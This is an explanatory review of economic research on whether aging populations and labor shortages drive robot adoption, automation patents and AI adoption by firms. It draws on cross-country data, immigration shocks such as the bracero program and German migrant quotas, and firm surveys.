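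American data also support the assumption that robots replace middle-aged workers in particular. The ratio of blue-collar workers to white-collar and service workers falls sharply from about age 50 or 55. In areas where robots spread between 1990 and 2007, it was mainly people aged 35 to 54 who lost jobs and wages. The losses were mild for those over 55 and absent for those over 65. Acemoglu and Restrepo also found that aging raised the relative wages of manufacturing workers, especially blue-collar ones, as would be expected if these workers had become scarce.

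Educated workers and women are less likely to do blue-collar work, so more schooling and more employment among women should both make production workers scarce and encourage the use of robots. In the OECD, more schooling was associated with more robots, but women's employment had no consistent relationship with them, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call potentially puzzling. Women's employment can change quickly for many reasons, including the growth of service industries, and they had no equivalent of birth rates to isolate its effect. Until someone finds a better test, this result is a small piece of evidence against the idea that any shortage of production workers leads to automation.

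### Which industries respond most

Acemoglu and Restrepo found in data on 19 industries in 58 countries that fast-aging countries installed more robots even within the same industry. They compared countries within industries because aging countries with more car factories would have more robots even without a shortage of workers.

Acemoglu and Restrepo also tested whether aging increases robot adoption more in industries that depend on middle-aged workers. A 10-point rise in the aging ratio added 0.25 robots per thousand workers each year in chemicals, plastics and pharmaceuticals, which rely heavily on these workers, but only 0.05 in textiles, which do not. The increase was also larger where robots can do more of the work, as in metal products compared with agriculture. These differences remained when they compared industries within the same country, so a national policy that encouraged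 all industries to automate equally could not have caused them.

Data on productivity and pay cover fewer countries (24) and a shorter period, 1995 to 2007. For the average industry, aging had no detectable effect on value added per worker (the value of what an industry produces, minus the materials and services it buys, divided by its number of workers). But a 10-point rise in the aging ratio increased value added per worker by 16% more in an industry ranked near the top for ease of automation than in one near the bottom. Automation may therefore make up for the loss of middle-aged workers in a car plant without much effect on the whole economy.

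The labor share fell in aging countries, and fell further in the industries that the Boston Consulting Group identified as best suited to robots. But when Acemoglu and Restrepo used the ranking of replaceable tasks instead, their estimate of the additional fall was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The productivity result holds with both measures, so it is more secure than the labor share result. In industries that rely on middle-aged workers, the labor share held up better, as one would expect if firms had to pay more for scarce workers whom machines could only partly replace.

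### Older workers or fewer workers?

Another pair of economists attribute robot adoption to slow population growth. Abeliansky and Prettner (2021), in *Population Growth and Automation Density*, describe an economy in which people can invest their savings in two kinds of capital. Ordinary machines need workers to operate them, while robots do the same work as people. Output is

Y = K^α × (L + P)^(1−α)

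where K is ordinary machines, L is workers, P is robots and α is the importance of ordinary machines in production. A robot earns what a worker earns. Savers divide their money so that both investments pay the same return, which requires K = α/(1−α) × (L + P).

Suppose savers have 200 units to invest and α is one third, so there must be one ordinary machine for every two workers or robots.

| Workers | Ordinary machines | Robots | Robots per worker |
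|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 107 | 93 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 1.00 |
| 80 | 93 | 107 | 1.33 |

With 80 workers instead of 100, the same 100 robots would come to 1.25 per worker. In the model, the ratio rises further, to 1.33, because savers move money from machines that have lost their operators into robots, which don't need any. The model assumes that everyone works and does not distinguish workers by age, so only the growth in their number matters.

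Abeliansky and Prettner tested the prediction on 60 countries between 1993 and 2013, averaging the data over three-year periods. Within countries over time, a 1% rise in population growth was associated with about 2% slower growth in robots per inhabitant. Both are relative changes, so a 1% rise takes population growth from 1% a year to 1.01%. The published version, *Automation and population growth* (2023), reports the same estimate. The relationship is weaker and statistically insignificant in a simple comparison that pools all countries and periods. The within-country estimate is −2.0, below −1 as Abeliansky and Prettner expected, but its standard error of 0.9 makes it compatible with −1 as well.

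Abeliansky and Prettner see their work as complementary to Acemoglu and Restrepo's. The two explanations are hard to separate because a fall in births first slows population growth and later makes the workforce older. But if a country's population shrank by the same proportion at every age, Abeliansky and Prettner would expect more robots, while Acemoglu and Restrepo would not.

Acemoglu and Restrepo included the number of middle-aged people and the number of older people as separate variables. Growth in the middle-aged group went with less robot adoption, while growth in the older group went with more, by a similar amount. If any shortage of people encouraged robots, growth in either group should have reduced adoption. Once they accounted for the age mix, total population growth was not related to robot adoption. A dependency ratio based on the number of people over 65 was not related to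 it either, so the number of retirees probably doesn't matter.

This makes age composition the better-supported explanation. Abeliansky and Prettner's design also makes it hard to isolate the effect of a worker shortage. A baby raises population growth at once but joins the workforce two decades later, so over a three-year period population growth affects the workforce mainly through migration. Migration depends partly on where firms are hiring, and they had no outside source of variation, such as past birth rates. Sweden fits their theory poorly. Its population grew by 0.83% a year between 2010 and 2015, the fastest among the nine countries with the most robots per worker at the time. Only four countries now have more robots per manufacturing employee, according to Evertiq's *Bara fyra länder har mer robotiserad industri än Sverige* (2026).

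### China and the latest robot counts

Acemoglu and Restrepo's robot data end in 2014, before most of China's robots existed. Factories worldwide had 5 million robots in 2025, more than double the number seven years earlier, according to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). China installed 354,000 robots in 2025, 59% of all installations worldwide. The United States came second with about 38,500, followed by Japan with 36,000, South Korea with 30,000 and Germany with just under 25,000.

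China's rank in robots per worker depends heavily on the estimate of its manufacturing workforce. IFR's *Global Robot Density in Factories Doubled in Seven Years* (2024) placed China third in the world. In its next ranking, IFR used updated Chinese employment figures and placed the country 22nd, with 166 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, although its number of robots had not fallen. The world average also fell, from 162 to 132, in a year when factories were adding robots. IFR has since replaced the older figures, so they no longer support the claim that China has overtaken Germany or Japan in robots per worker.

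China's rise fits the theory, since the country is both aging and installing robots quickly, but the government has also promoted robots. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reports that IFR's president, Jane Heffner, credited China's success in modernizing its industry to a national robotics strategy that began ten years earlier. IFR also expects labor shortages to keep driving Chinese demand, although a trade association's forecast is weak evidence about causes. A government that expects to run short of workers has a reason to subsidize robots, so the strategy may be partly a response to aging. Researchers therefore cannot tell from birth rates whether a factory owner bought a robot because wages had risen or because an official worried about demographics offered a subsidy.

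China is also becoming less dependent on robots from older countries. According to Acemoglu and Restrepo, Germany and Japan made more than 80% of the robots installed in factories worldwide in 2017. In 2025, Chinese companies supplied 55% of the robots installed in China. Those robots were almost a third of all robots installed worldwide, based on IFR's figures.

Robot installations have since stalled or fallen in the countries that led the earlier expansion. They fell by 19% in Japan and 8% in Germany in 2025, and have stayed at about 31,000 a year in South Korea since 2019. This does not contradict the earlier findings, which concern changes over two decades, and the total number of robots can still grow when annual installations are steady. India has plenty of young workers, so a labor shortage probably does not explain why installations there grew by an average of 27% a year between 2020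 and 2025, to almost 10,500. Robots that aging countries developed for themselves may now be cheap and capable enough for Indian factories to want them too.

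## What happens to automation when the supply of workers suddenly changes?

Aging changes a workforce over decades, and savings, schooling and industrial policy can also change in that time. When a government closes a border or assigns immigrants to particular regions, the supply of workers changes within a few years while most other things stay the same. If automation then changes in the affected places and not elsewhere, the supply of workers is the likely cause. Because the date of the change is known, researchers can also check whether affected and unaffected places were following different trends beforehand, and see how long inventors take to respond.

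### Immigrants assigned to German regions

About 2.5 million ethnic Germans moved to Germany from Eastern Europe between 1990 and 2006, equal to 6.7% of the German workforce. Most took low-skilled manual jobs. At first they could live where they liked, and many chose regions with factory work or settled near the national reception center. From 1996, most West German states assigned them to regions using quotas based mainly on population, area and tax revenue. Anyone who moved away within three years risked losing welfare benefits.

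In *Labor supply and automation innovation* (2024), Danzer, Feuerbaum and Gaessler compared 127 West German regions between 1991 and 2006. They measured arrivals under the policy as a percentage of each region's earlier low-skilled workforce (unskilled manual workers and the unemployed). This share averaged 12% and ranged from 1% to 25%. They also trained a program to sort European patents by their text, counting a patent as automation if it covered a machine or software that works without continuing human help.

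A 10% increase in the low-skilled workforce lowered the share of automation in a region's patents by 3.3 percentage points, from an average of 27%. For the average region, this means about 2.5 fewer automation patents a year out of 24. The number of other patents hardly changed, so companies seem to have turned away from automation in particular.

When Danzer and colleagues repeated the analysis using the settlement pattern from the years of free choice instead of the quotas, the estimated effect was about 60% smaller. Immigrants had preferred manufacturing regions, where firms also had the most work to automate, and this partly hid the effect. Migration probably hid the effect of aging in the American studies in the same way.

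The effect was largest in the fourth year of the policy and then faded toward zero. A delay is plausible, since most research projects take about two years to reach a patent application. The effect may have faded because the number of arrivals fell every year. The exact timing is uncertain, because in the 2020 version of *Labor Supply and Automation Innovation* the effect peaked after two years.

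Danzer and colleagues found no effect on wages. Collective agreements covered more than two thirds of German workers throughout the 1990s, so wages could not easily fall, and low-skilled employment grew instead. Danzer and colleagues acknowledge that their study therefore does not directly test models in which labor scarcity encourages automation by raising wages. It does support the broader idea that a factory has a reason to automate when it cannot fill its vacancies at the agreed wage, and that this reason weakens when applicants arrive.

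Almost all of the fall came from large manufacturers. Danzer and colleagues think these companies had been inventing machinery for their own factories, because patents on automated processes fell significantly and patents on automated products did not. But the two estimates are nearly the same size, so the difference in significance is weak evidence. They also report that the effect occurred only in tight labor markets, where workers are scarce. This is doubtful too, because the difference between the two groups of regions is not statistically significant. In addition, the notes to their results define a tight market as one with above-average unemployment, which is the opposite of the usual meaning.

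### The end of the bracero program

Beginning in 1942, the bracero program, a series of agreements with Mexico, let American farms hire Mexican workers for a season. By the 1950s, farms were hiring several hundred thousand a year. President Kennedy's administration argued that the program held down the pay of American farm workers, and in 1962 it raised the wage that farmers had to offer braceros. President Johnson's administration ended the program on December 31, 1964, and farms lost this supply of workers. In 1965, two agricultural economists predicted that any gain in wages would be "almost completely nullified by an accompanying intensification of mechanization".

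Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2017), in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, tested whether American farm workers had gained. They collected records from government archives and compared states by the share of Mexicans in their seasonal farm workforce in 1955. In six states, including California and Texas, the share was above 20%. For a state where braceros made up 30% of these workers, their model predicts that wages would rise by

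- about 12% if farms could not adjust at all;
- about 3% if farms could buy more equipment of the kind they already used;
- nothing if farms could switch to a method that needs fewer workers.

To see how the last prediction works, suppose ten equal tomato farms have 60 workers between them. Five pick by hand with 10 workers each, and five use harvesting machines with 2 workers each. If 16 workers leave, two of the hand-picking farms can switch to machines. Three farms then pick by hand with 30 workers in total, and seven use machines with 14. Each farm that still picks by hand has 10 workers, as before, so an extra worker is worth just as much to it and the wage stays the same.

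Clemens and colleagues rejected the wage increase that their model predicts if technology does not change, and they could not reject zero effect on wages or employment. They attribute this largely to farms adopting less labor-intensive technology and changing which crops they grew, though their evidence for these causes is less direct than their evidence on wages. Still, the result fits Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, in which the cost of a machine limits how far a labor shortage can raise pay.

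Farms could have done all this with existing machines. *Labor Supply and Directed Technical Change* (San, 2021) examines whether the end of the program also led to new inventions. San compared 16 crops, from lettuce, where foreign workers did 55% of seasonal work in 1964, to tobacco, where they did 2%. San used a text search to assign 2,563 American patents for harvesting and mowing to the crops they mentioned.

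After the program ended, each additional percentage point in a crop's share of foreign workers was associated with 3.3% more patents a year, or 2.3% more when patents were weighted by citations. A crop whose share was 16 points higher (one standard deviation) gained about three patents a year, on top of an earlier average of four. The difference between crops appeared only after 1964, grew for three or four years, and then lasted for at least 15. San infers that some of the inventions were nearly ready, because the increase began quickly, and that most were new, because it lasted so long.

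If a shortage of workers encourages inventions that replace them, it should have the largest effect on the tasks that take the most labor. San tested this using California records of the hours of labor each crop required.

| Type of technology | Average share of a crop's labor | Change in patents per point of foreign workers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working the soil | 15% | −0.5% | −2.0% to 0.9% |
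| Cultivating | 26% | 0.9% | −0.1% to 1.8% |
| Harvesting | 50% | 3.1% | 2.3% to 4.0% |

The theory predicts this pattern, although the amount of labor a task takes is only a rough guide to whether an invention replaces workers. San used this measure because patents often don't mention labor. A 1973 patent for a grape harvester, which replaced pickers, does not contain the words "labor", "work" or "job".

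Sixteen crops are a small sample, and farmers may have relied on braceros for crops that engineers were about to mechanize anyway. But San found that a crop's use of foreign workers was unrelated to its value, its yield or its need for labor. The estimate was similar or larger when San predicted each crop's use of foreign workers from its distance from Mexico and from where Mexican Americans lived in 1940.

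The new machines did not fully compensate farmers for the loss of braceros. In states that had employed braceros, farm values fell in the counties that had depended on them most, and stayed lower. Together with the wage result, this suggests that landowners lost and domestic farm workers did not gain, although consumers or farmers elsewhere may have benefited from the inventions.

### The Mississippi flood of 1927

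Farmers in the American South had gone through something similar a generation earlier. The Great Mississippi Flood of 1927 drove many Black residents out of the flooded counties, and most of the population loss lasted. Hornbeck and Naidu (2014), in *When the Levee Breaks*, compared these counties with similar ones nearby that had stayed dry. Over time, landowners in the flooded counties modernized their farms and used more capital relative to those in the dry counties. The landowners in the flooded counties had tried to stop Black workers from leaving, which suggests that they preferred cheap labor to machines while they could get it.

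This is evidence about adopting machines, not inventing them. It also isolates the effect of losing workers less well than the bracero case does, because a flood damages land and buildings too, and a landowner who has to rebuild may modernize even with plenty of workers.

An increase in the supply of workers can also lead to more invention. Danzer and colleagues cite a study by Doran and Yoon, who found that low-skilled immigrants raised the overall rate of invention in the United States in the early 20th century. Those immigrants were also customers, so they may have enlarged the market for inventions of every kind, and some may have been inventors themselves. San notes that braceros were temporary guest workers, so their departure comes closer to a change in the supply of labor alone. The German and bracero studies also concern inventions that replace workers, rather than invention overall.

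### How strongly inventors respond to wages

These events show the effect of having more or fewer workers, but not how much automation a given rise in wages would cause. *Induced Automation Innovation* (Hémous, Olsen and colleagues, 2024) estimates this for 3,236 companies that patented automated machinery between 1997 and 2011. Many such companies sell their machines abroad, so the wages that matter to them are the ones their customers pay. The paper uses the countries where each company had taken out patents before 1995 to estimate where its customers were, then averages those countries' wages.

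Hémous and colleagues found that when average low-skill wages across a company's markets rose by 1%, it filed between 2% and 5% more automation patents about two years later as a result. A 5% wage rise in a country that makes up a fifth of the company's market would raise that average by about 1%. Their most convincing comparisons are between companies based in the same country but selling to different ones, since a tax change or recession at home would affect both. The same companies' other machinery patents changed little. Higher minimum wages also led to more automation patents, though this estimate comes from only 22 countries and is less precise for wages abroad.

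Higher pay for workers with college degrees had the opposite effect, of about the same size. According to the University of Zurich's *Rising Wages Drive Innovation in Automation Technology*, this is because automated machinery often needs highly qualified people to install and operate it. So if a shortage raised everyone's pay by the same percentage, automation patents might hardly change. This is another reason to think the mix of workers matters more than their total number, as Acemoglu and Restrepo found for age.

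Hémous and colleagues also studied the Hartz reforms, which Germany introduced between 2003 and 2005. The reforms cut long-term unemployment benefits, subsidized wages for people who struggled to find work and loosened the rules on temporary jobs. Low-skill labor costs then stagnated while high-skill costs kept rising. To exclude other effects of the reforms, the researchers looked only at companies based outside Germany. Between 2005 and 2010, automation patents grew about 27% less at a company with a tenth of its market in Germany than at one with no German market. The difference had been moving the other way before the reforms and began to reverse after 2010, possibly because of the financial crisis.

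The direction of this result supports the theory, but its size is hard to explain by wages alone. Low-skill pay in Germany fell by about 12% relative to high-skill pay, compared with the rest of the world. For a company with a tenth of its market in Germany, that is a change of about 1.2%. With the elasticity of 2.5 that Hémous and colleagues use, the company's automation patents should have fallen by about 3%, not 27%. They consider the two results consistent, but their calculation applies the whole German change to a company that is only partly exposed to it. The reforms also made vacancies easier to fill, which could account for some of the gap. Some other change in the German market may also have contributed.

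Hémous and colleagues compared their main estimate with earlier work on factories. Lewis (2011), in *Immigration, Skill Mix, and Capital Skill Complementarity*, found that American manufacturing plants adopted less automation where immigration had raised the number of low-skilled workers relative to middle-skilled ones. From this, Hémous and colleagues calculate that a 1% rise in low-skill wages relative to high-skill wages goes with about 3.6% more adoption. The equivalent figures from Acemoglu and Restrepo's study of aging are 3.9% for adopting robots and 1.5% for inventing them. These conversions require many assumptions, but it is encouraging that such different methods give estimates of the same order of magnitude.

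Companies stop adopting a machine once every suitable factory has it, but invention can continue for longer because each invention gives other inventors something to build on. In a simulation by Hémous and colleagues, a lasting 10% fall in high-skill pay relative to low-skill pay raised the share of automation in machinery patents by 4.3 percentage points, and more than half of that increase came from companies learning from each other's inventions.

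### Applying the results to aging and AI

The ethnic Germans and the braceros were mostly working-age manual workers. Their arrival or departure changed the number of production workers relative to everyone else, as aging does in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model. The cases therefore support one part of that model, that a scarcity of production workers leads to automation. They do not test whether a 60-year-old is a poor substitute for a 40-year-old on an assembly line, because none of these events changed workers' ages without also changing their number.

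Aging also shrinks the workforce more slowly. Bracero farmers lost much of their workforce within a few years, while employers in an aging country can see a shortage coming decades ahead. They have more time to develop machines, but also more time to find alternatives, so the effect per missing worker could be larger or smaller than in these cases. Inventors seem to respond within two to four years, which is fast enough to keep up with aging.

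The results are harder to apply to AI because nearly all the work studied was manual. Higher pay for skilled workers made automated machinery less attractive because skilled people run the machines. That effect may not hold for AI, which can do some of the skilled work itself. High pay for programmers makes AI more expensive to build, but it also makes software that can write code more valuable. Hémous and colleagues leave open whether rising high-skill wages have encouraged the development of AI.

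AI developers also resemble the machine makers in Hémous and colleagues' study more than the large German manufacturers, which apparently invented for their own factories. AI developers sell to customers in many countries, so a shortage of clerks in one region might change which tools local firms buy without changing what developers build. Wages across their whole market would have more effect on what they build.

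San suggests that AI might limit its own growth. If abundant labor discourages automation, then AI that puts people out of work makes labor more abundant and cheaper, which weakens the incentive to develop more AI. This would slow AI development only while software costs about as much as the people it replaces.

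## Do firms in older countries adopt more AI?

The evidence so far concerns machines for farms and factories. For AI, the largest study is Nguyen's analysis of the World Bank's survey of firms in 144 countries between 2022 and 2025. Nguyen found that a 10-point rise in a country's old-age dependency ratio is associated with a 0.6-percentage-point rise in the share of firms that adopt AI or automation. Only 1.9% of the firms had adopted either, so this is a relative increase of about 30%. But few of the adopters mentioned AI, so the evidence on AI itself is much weaker.

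### What counts as adoption

About 14,000 firms described a new or improved process, and Nguyen had the language model Claude sort their answers into three tiers.

| Tier | Firms | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit AI | 221 | A Romanian firm's AI system checks the mounting of components on a board, which an operator used to do |
| Automation or robotics | 1,435 | Robots at a German manufacturer weld sheets that workers used to weld by hand |
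| Neither | All others | A Danish firm's new software makes ordering more efficient and reduces food waste |

Firms in the top two tiers count as adopters. Nguyen sorted 50 answers by hand and agreed with the model on 45, so sorting errors are probably not a large problem.

More seriously, as mentioned earlier, the method counts AI tools that assist workers as labor-saving. Under its instructions, Claude puts a firm in the top tier if the firm mentions a technology such as ChatGPT, image recognition or predictive models, whether or not any worker lost a task. But Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026), in *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, found that AI raised labor productivity by 4% at European firms without reducing employment, at least in the short run. Nguyen's results are therefore better evidence about whether firms adopt AI than about whether they replace workers with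 it.

Firms' descriptions also leave out most of their use of AI. Denmark has the highest share of adopters in Nguyen's data, at 15.5%. But *Who Adopts AI?* (Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues, 2026) reports that 42% of Danish firms said they used AI when the EU's statistical office asked them directly in 2025. Nguyen's figure for Germany is 5%, while NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* puts the share of firms using AI in Germany, the United States, Britain and Australia at roughly 70%. Managers whose staff write emails with a chatbot may not think of it as a new process, so they may leave it out of their descriptions.

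The survey also leaves out older automation because it covers only recent changes. South Korea has the most robots per worker in the world but is not in the top 30 of Nguyen's adoption ranking. Mongolia is ninth, although it has only 8 people over 65 for every 100 of working age.

### Does aging cause the difference?

Older countries tend to be richer, and rich firms can afford more technology. Nguyen therefore controlled for income per person, internet use, firm size, sector, world region and survey year. Because of the regional control, the estimate comes from comparing countries in the same region, such as Slovenia and Azerbaijan, rather than Slovenia and Chad. The estimate is 0.8 points when controlling only for region and year. Adding the other controls lowers it to 0.6, so income and internet use explain only a small part of it.

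Like Acemoglu and Restrepo in their robot study, Nguyen also used an instrumental variable. A country with many people in their early forties in 2000 was bound to have many in their late sixties in 2025. Nguyen took each country's age groups in 2000 and projected them forward using the world's average survival rates, so that recent migration and differences in health care could not affect the prediction. In a simpler linear model, this raised the estimate from 0.7 to 0.9 points. (Parts of Nguyen's text give some effects at a tenth of their size, and the conclusion puts the main one at 0.15 points. The figures here follow the coefficients in the tables.)

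Nguyen takes the larger estimate as a sign that hidden differences between countries are not inflating the result. This is too optimistic, because if countries with many middle-aged people in 2000 also had better technical schools, the schools would raise both estimates. Nguyen concedes in a footnote that the method may only move this problem back in time. Acemoglu and Restrepo could check whether robots spread faster in a country when it was aging faster, but Nguyen's data cover only four years, too few for such a test.

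Nguyen's results on pay suggest that unmeasured differences matter. With controls for national income, internet use, sector, region and year, a 10-point rise in the dependency ratio is associated with about 41% higher wages per worker and 44% more output per worker. These effects are too large for labor scarcity alone to be a plausible explanation, though Nguyen regards them as a sign that firms are replacing scarce labor. Older countries probably also have more productive firms for other reasons, and productive firms may adopt more technology wherever they are.

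Firms in older countries also report more innovation of every kind, by about 5.5 points per 10-point rise in the ratio, so some of the extra automation may come from a general tendency to try new things, or to report them. When Nguyen looked only at firms that had innovated, the coefficient on aging fell by about a third and was significant only at the 10% level. The higher rate of innovation contrasts with Lehr's finding that aging reduces research and patenting in American regions, though introducing a new process is easier than inventing one.

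The World Bank deliberately surveys some kinds of firms more than others and supplies weights that restore the true mix. With these weights, the estimate falls by more than half and is no longer distinguishable from zero. Nguyen explains that the weights give more influence to small firms in poor countries, which rarely automate. This explanation is reasonable, but it means the finding applies to the firms in the sample and may not hold for a typical firm.

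### Which firms respond

| Group | Change in adoption per 10-point rise in the ratio | Distinguishable from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 1.2 points | Yes |
| Services | 0.3 points | No |
| Small firms (under 20 workers) | 0.3 points | Barely |
| Medium firms (20 to 99) | 0.5 points | No |
| Large firms (100 or more) | 1.6 points | Yes |
| Low-income countries | 0.9 points | Barely |
| Middle-income countries | 0.7 points | Yes |
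| Advanced economies | 0.7 points | No |

Nguyen concludes that the result comes mainly from large firms, because they can spread the fixed cost of new equipment over more output. The gap between large and small firms is narrower in relative terms. About 3.5% of large firms and 0.9% of small ones are adopters, so a 10-point rise in the ratio is associated with roughly 45% more adoption among large firms and a third more among small ones.

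The estimate for advanced economies is as large as the one for middle-income countries, but it comes from only 27 countries, most of them already old. It is compatible with anything from a fall of about 1.4 points to a rise of about 2.8. Japan, where an effect of aging should be easiest to see, is not in the sample. Nguyen repeated the main analysis without the "high-income OECD" region to check whether the richest and oldest countries explained the result. But that region has 3,712 firms, exactly the number surveyed in the United States and Canada, so Germany, Denmark and Switzerland stayed in the analysis. The separate estimate for middle-income countries is a better check, and it shows a clear effect.

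Labor-intensive firms respond more to aging, as we would expect if they are trying to save on labor. Nguyen estimates that the coefficient on aging is about a third larger for a firm that spends 40% of its sales on labor than for one that spends 10%. Firms in older countries are also more likely to name an inadequately educated workforce as their biggest obstacle, by 3.4 points for each 10-point rise in the ratio. This is consistent with a shortage of workers, but Nguyen notes that it could also reflect poor schools or mismatched skills.

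Aging is also associated with more firms selling such technology, in both services and manufacturing. Nguyen counted 589 firms with a new product that used AI or automation, such as a Hungarian system that predicts a shop's needs with fewer staff. A 10-point rise in the ratio is associated with an increase of about 0.2 percentage points in the share of firms with such a product, from a base of 0.7%. Nguyen suggests that these firms serve customers who are short of workers, although the survey does not identify the customers.

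### How much of this is about AI?

The share of firms that explicitly mentioned AI was 0.25% (221 firms), and a 10-point rise in the ratio is associated with an increase of about 0.1 percentage points in that share. Relative to its base, this increase is at least as large as the main effect, but it is significant only at the 10% level and is based on an average of fewer than two firms per country. About a sixth of all the firms answered in 2022, before or just after ChatGPT was released.

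Nguyen reports that the order of the sectors reverses for explicit AI, with service firms more likely than manufacturers to use it at any level of aging. Nguyen does not separately estimate how aging affects service firms' use of AI in their own work, so it remains unknown whether offices in older countries adopt more AI than those in younger ones. For AI and automation together, the effect of aging in services is small and uncertain.

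The study's clearest effects are also in countries where firms use little AI. In developing economies, AI has hardly spread beyond a small group of professionals, according to *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution* (Fan and Nguyen, 2026). Most adopters there are probably factories with new production lines. So the study extends the robot findings to poorer countries and more kinds of equipment, but adds only a little about software for office work.

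### More retirees or an older workforce?

Nguyen's main result depends on the old-age dependency ratio, but in Acemoglu and Restrepo's robot study, a similar ratio had no detectable effect once they accounted for the workforce's age mix.

The two studies could still be consistent. Countries with many retirees usually have many workers in their late fifties too, so Nguyen's ratio may reflect the age mix of the workforce, which Nguyen did not include. Another possibility is that AI and newer kinds of automation respond to a general shortage of workers in a way that robots did not. If so, firms would be expected to adopt more where the working-age population is shrinking or growing slowly, but Nguyen found no such relationship, and the estimate had the opposite sign. Low fertility did not predict adoption either.

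Nguyen acknowledges a third possibility, that the dependency ratio reflects cheaper capital in older countries. A simple test would include both age ratios in the same analysis. If the age mix then accounted for the effect, the mechanism would probably be the one Acemoglu and Restrepo describe, which depends on physical work and gives little reason to expect more AI in offices.

### Firms that cannot fill vacancies

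Studies of individual firms can measure a labor shortage directly instead of inferring it from the age of a country's population. *Evidence on the Adoption of Artificial Intelligence* (Carioli, Czarnitzki and Fernández, 2026) uses surveys of 2,973 German firms. In 2017, 37% of them had vacancies that they could not fill, filled late or filled with someone who lacked the required skills. By the 2019 survey, 4.2% of these firms had begun to use AI, compared with 2.1% of the others. For an average-sized firm, having five such vacancies raised the estimated chance of adopting AI from 2.4% to about 4.6%. Later surveys covering AI use up to 2024 also show more adoption among firms that had a shortage in 2017.

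A firm might have vacancies because it is expanding or already planning to use AI. Carioli and colleagues therefore predicted worker shortages from the number of people who worked at bankrupt firms in the district and the number of vacancies at similar firms nearby. Using bankruptcies is sensible because they release workers for reasons that have little to do with another firm's interest in AI. Vacancies at similar firms are a less convincing predictor because a local software boom could increase both hiring and AI use.

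The effect was concentrated among firms looking for university graduates, especially people with scientific and technical skills. Carioli and colleagues suggest that firms use AI to do work for which they can't find experts, or to help less qualified staff do it. If so, AI differs from the machinery that Hémous and colleagues studied, which became less attractive when skilled workers were expensive. But a firm that advertises for computer scientists may be hiring them to build AI, in which case its plans to adopt AI led to the vacancies, rather than the reverse. Only 86 firms in the main sample had adopted AI, too few to distinguish between these explanations.

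None of this concerns age directly, but aging can lead to labor shortages, and Asao, Seitani and colleagues (2025) found in *The Impact of Aging and AI on Japan's Labor Market* that it does in Japan. Firms short of workers also seem to turn to inputs other than AI. Harford, He and Qiu found that firms more exposed to labor shortages spend more on equipment and research the following year and employ fewer people relative to their assets. Each step from aging to shortages to AI therefore has some support, but the German study covers only the step from shortages to AI, and the shortage that mattered there was of graduates, not production workers.

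### Older workers use AI less

Aging may also slow the spread of AI, because older people have been slower to use it. For *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2024) surveyed 18,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations, including accountants, teachers and software developers, between November 2023 and January 2024. In these occupations, 41% had used ChatGPT for work. Within the same occupation, the likelihood of having used it fell by 0.7 percentage points with each year of age, so a 60-year-old was 14 points less likely to have used it than a 40-year-old. About two thirds of the gap remained after they accounted for workplace, tasks, experience, pay, wealth and sex. Pulito and colleagues also found that younger Danes report knowing more about AI.

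These differences may not last. A 40-year-old who uses ChatGPT today will probably not give it up at 60. According to Chicago Booth, older workers were especially likely to say they needed training, which employers can provide. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, followed up with a second survey in late 2024 and found that differences between demographic groups were smaller where employers encouraged chatbot use.

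Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, studied 24 industries in 15 EU countries from 2021 to 2025. Firms adopted more AI where workers aged 25 to 49 were most common, and less where workers under 25 or over 50 were. They suggest that workers aged 25 to 49 have useful experience and less fear that AI will take over their tasks. Another explanation, consistent with Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, is that industries with many middle-aged workers have the most to gain from replacing them. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations because it does not test whether such industries respond more strongly in countries that are aging faster. The age pattern was weaker in industries where AI could do or assist with more of the work.

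This does not contradict Nguyen's finding, because Cette and colleagues removed average differences between countries, which are what Nguyen studied. A shortage could encourage all of a country's firms to adopt AI, while the firms with the oldest staff still adopt it last.

The evidence on whether younger firms adopt more AI is mixed. Carioli and colleagues cite several studies in which younger firms are more likely to use AI. This would further slow adoption in aging countries, because people there start fewer firms, as Engbom found in Sweden. In Nguyen's data, however, older firms were slightly more likely to adopt, perhaps because most of that adoption was factory automation, which suits established manufacturers.

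Older workers' slower uptake of AI mostly concerns tools that people choose to use, such as chatbots. An employer can install a system that handles claims by itself whether or not older clerks would choose to use it. If older staff are slow to take up tools that assist them, an employer short of workers has more reason to buy software that works without them. Aging could then reduce the use of AI as an assistant and increase its use as a replacement, and a count of adopters would not show the change.

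## Is aging shaping what AI developers build?

A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build the most capable AI systems and sell them worldwide, so an insurance office in Osaka and one in Lagos may use the same model, although Japan's population is far older than Nigeria's. Acemoglu and Restrepo could study the invention of robots separately from their use because dozens of countries export and patent robots. Nearly all the leading AI developers are in two countries, which is too little variation to repeat that test for AI models, so the evidence has to come from developers' aims, their markets and government plans.

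A rough calculation suggests that aging in one country has little effect on what a company builds if it sells worldwide. Japan accounts for about 4% of world output. If aging raised Japanese wages by 10%, and AI developers' customers were distributed across countries in proportion to output, the average wage those customers pay would rise by 0.4%. Hémous and colleagues found that machinery makers filed 2% to 5% more automation patents for each 1% rise in their customers' low-skill wages. If AI developers responded as strongly, they would produce 1% or 2% more automation.

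Aging could matter more when many large economies go through it together. China, the European Union, Japan and South Korea make up about 40% of world output, and a 10% wage rise in all of them would imply 8% to 20% more automation. That estimate is probably too high for AI. Hémous and colleagues found that higher pay for graduates, who do much of the work that AI can do, leads to less automation. Also, where software already costs far less than a worker, a somewhat higher wage adds little reason to automate.

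### What developers aim for

OpenAI's charter commits it to making artificial general intelligence benefit everyone. OpenAI defines this as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Such systems would be just as valuable in a country with a young workforce as in an aging one. OpenAI's chief executive has since shifted the emphasis. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) writes of putting general AI in as many hands as possible, so that people can do increasingly valuable things with it. The two aims are compatible, since a system that can do most valuable work would let one person run a company without staff and let an existing company dismiss its staff.

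Neither document mentions aging or a shortage of workers. Mission statements are a poor guide to a company's daily choices, but a company building such systems to help countries that are short of workers would probably have said so, because that reason is uncontroversial.

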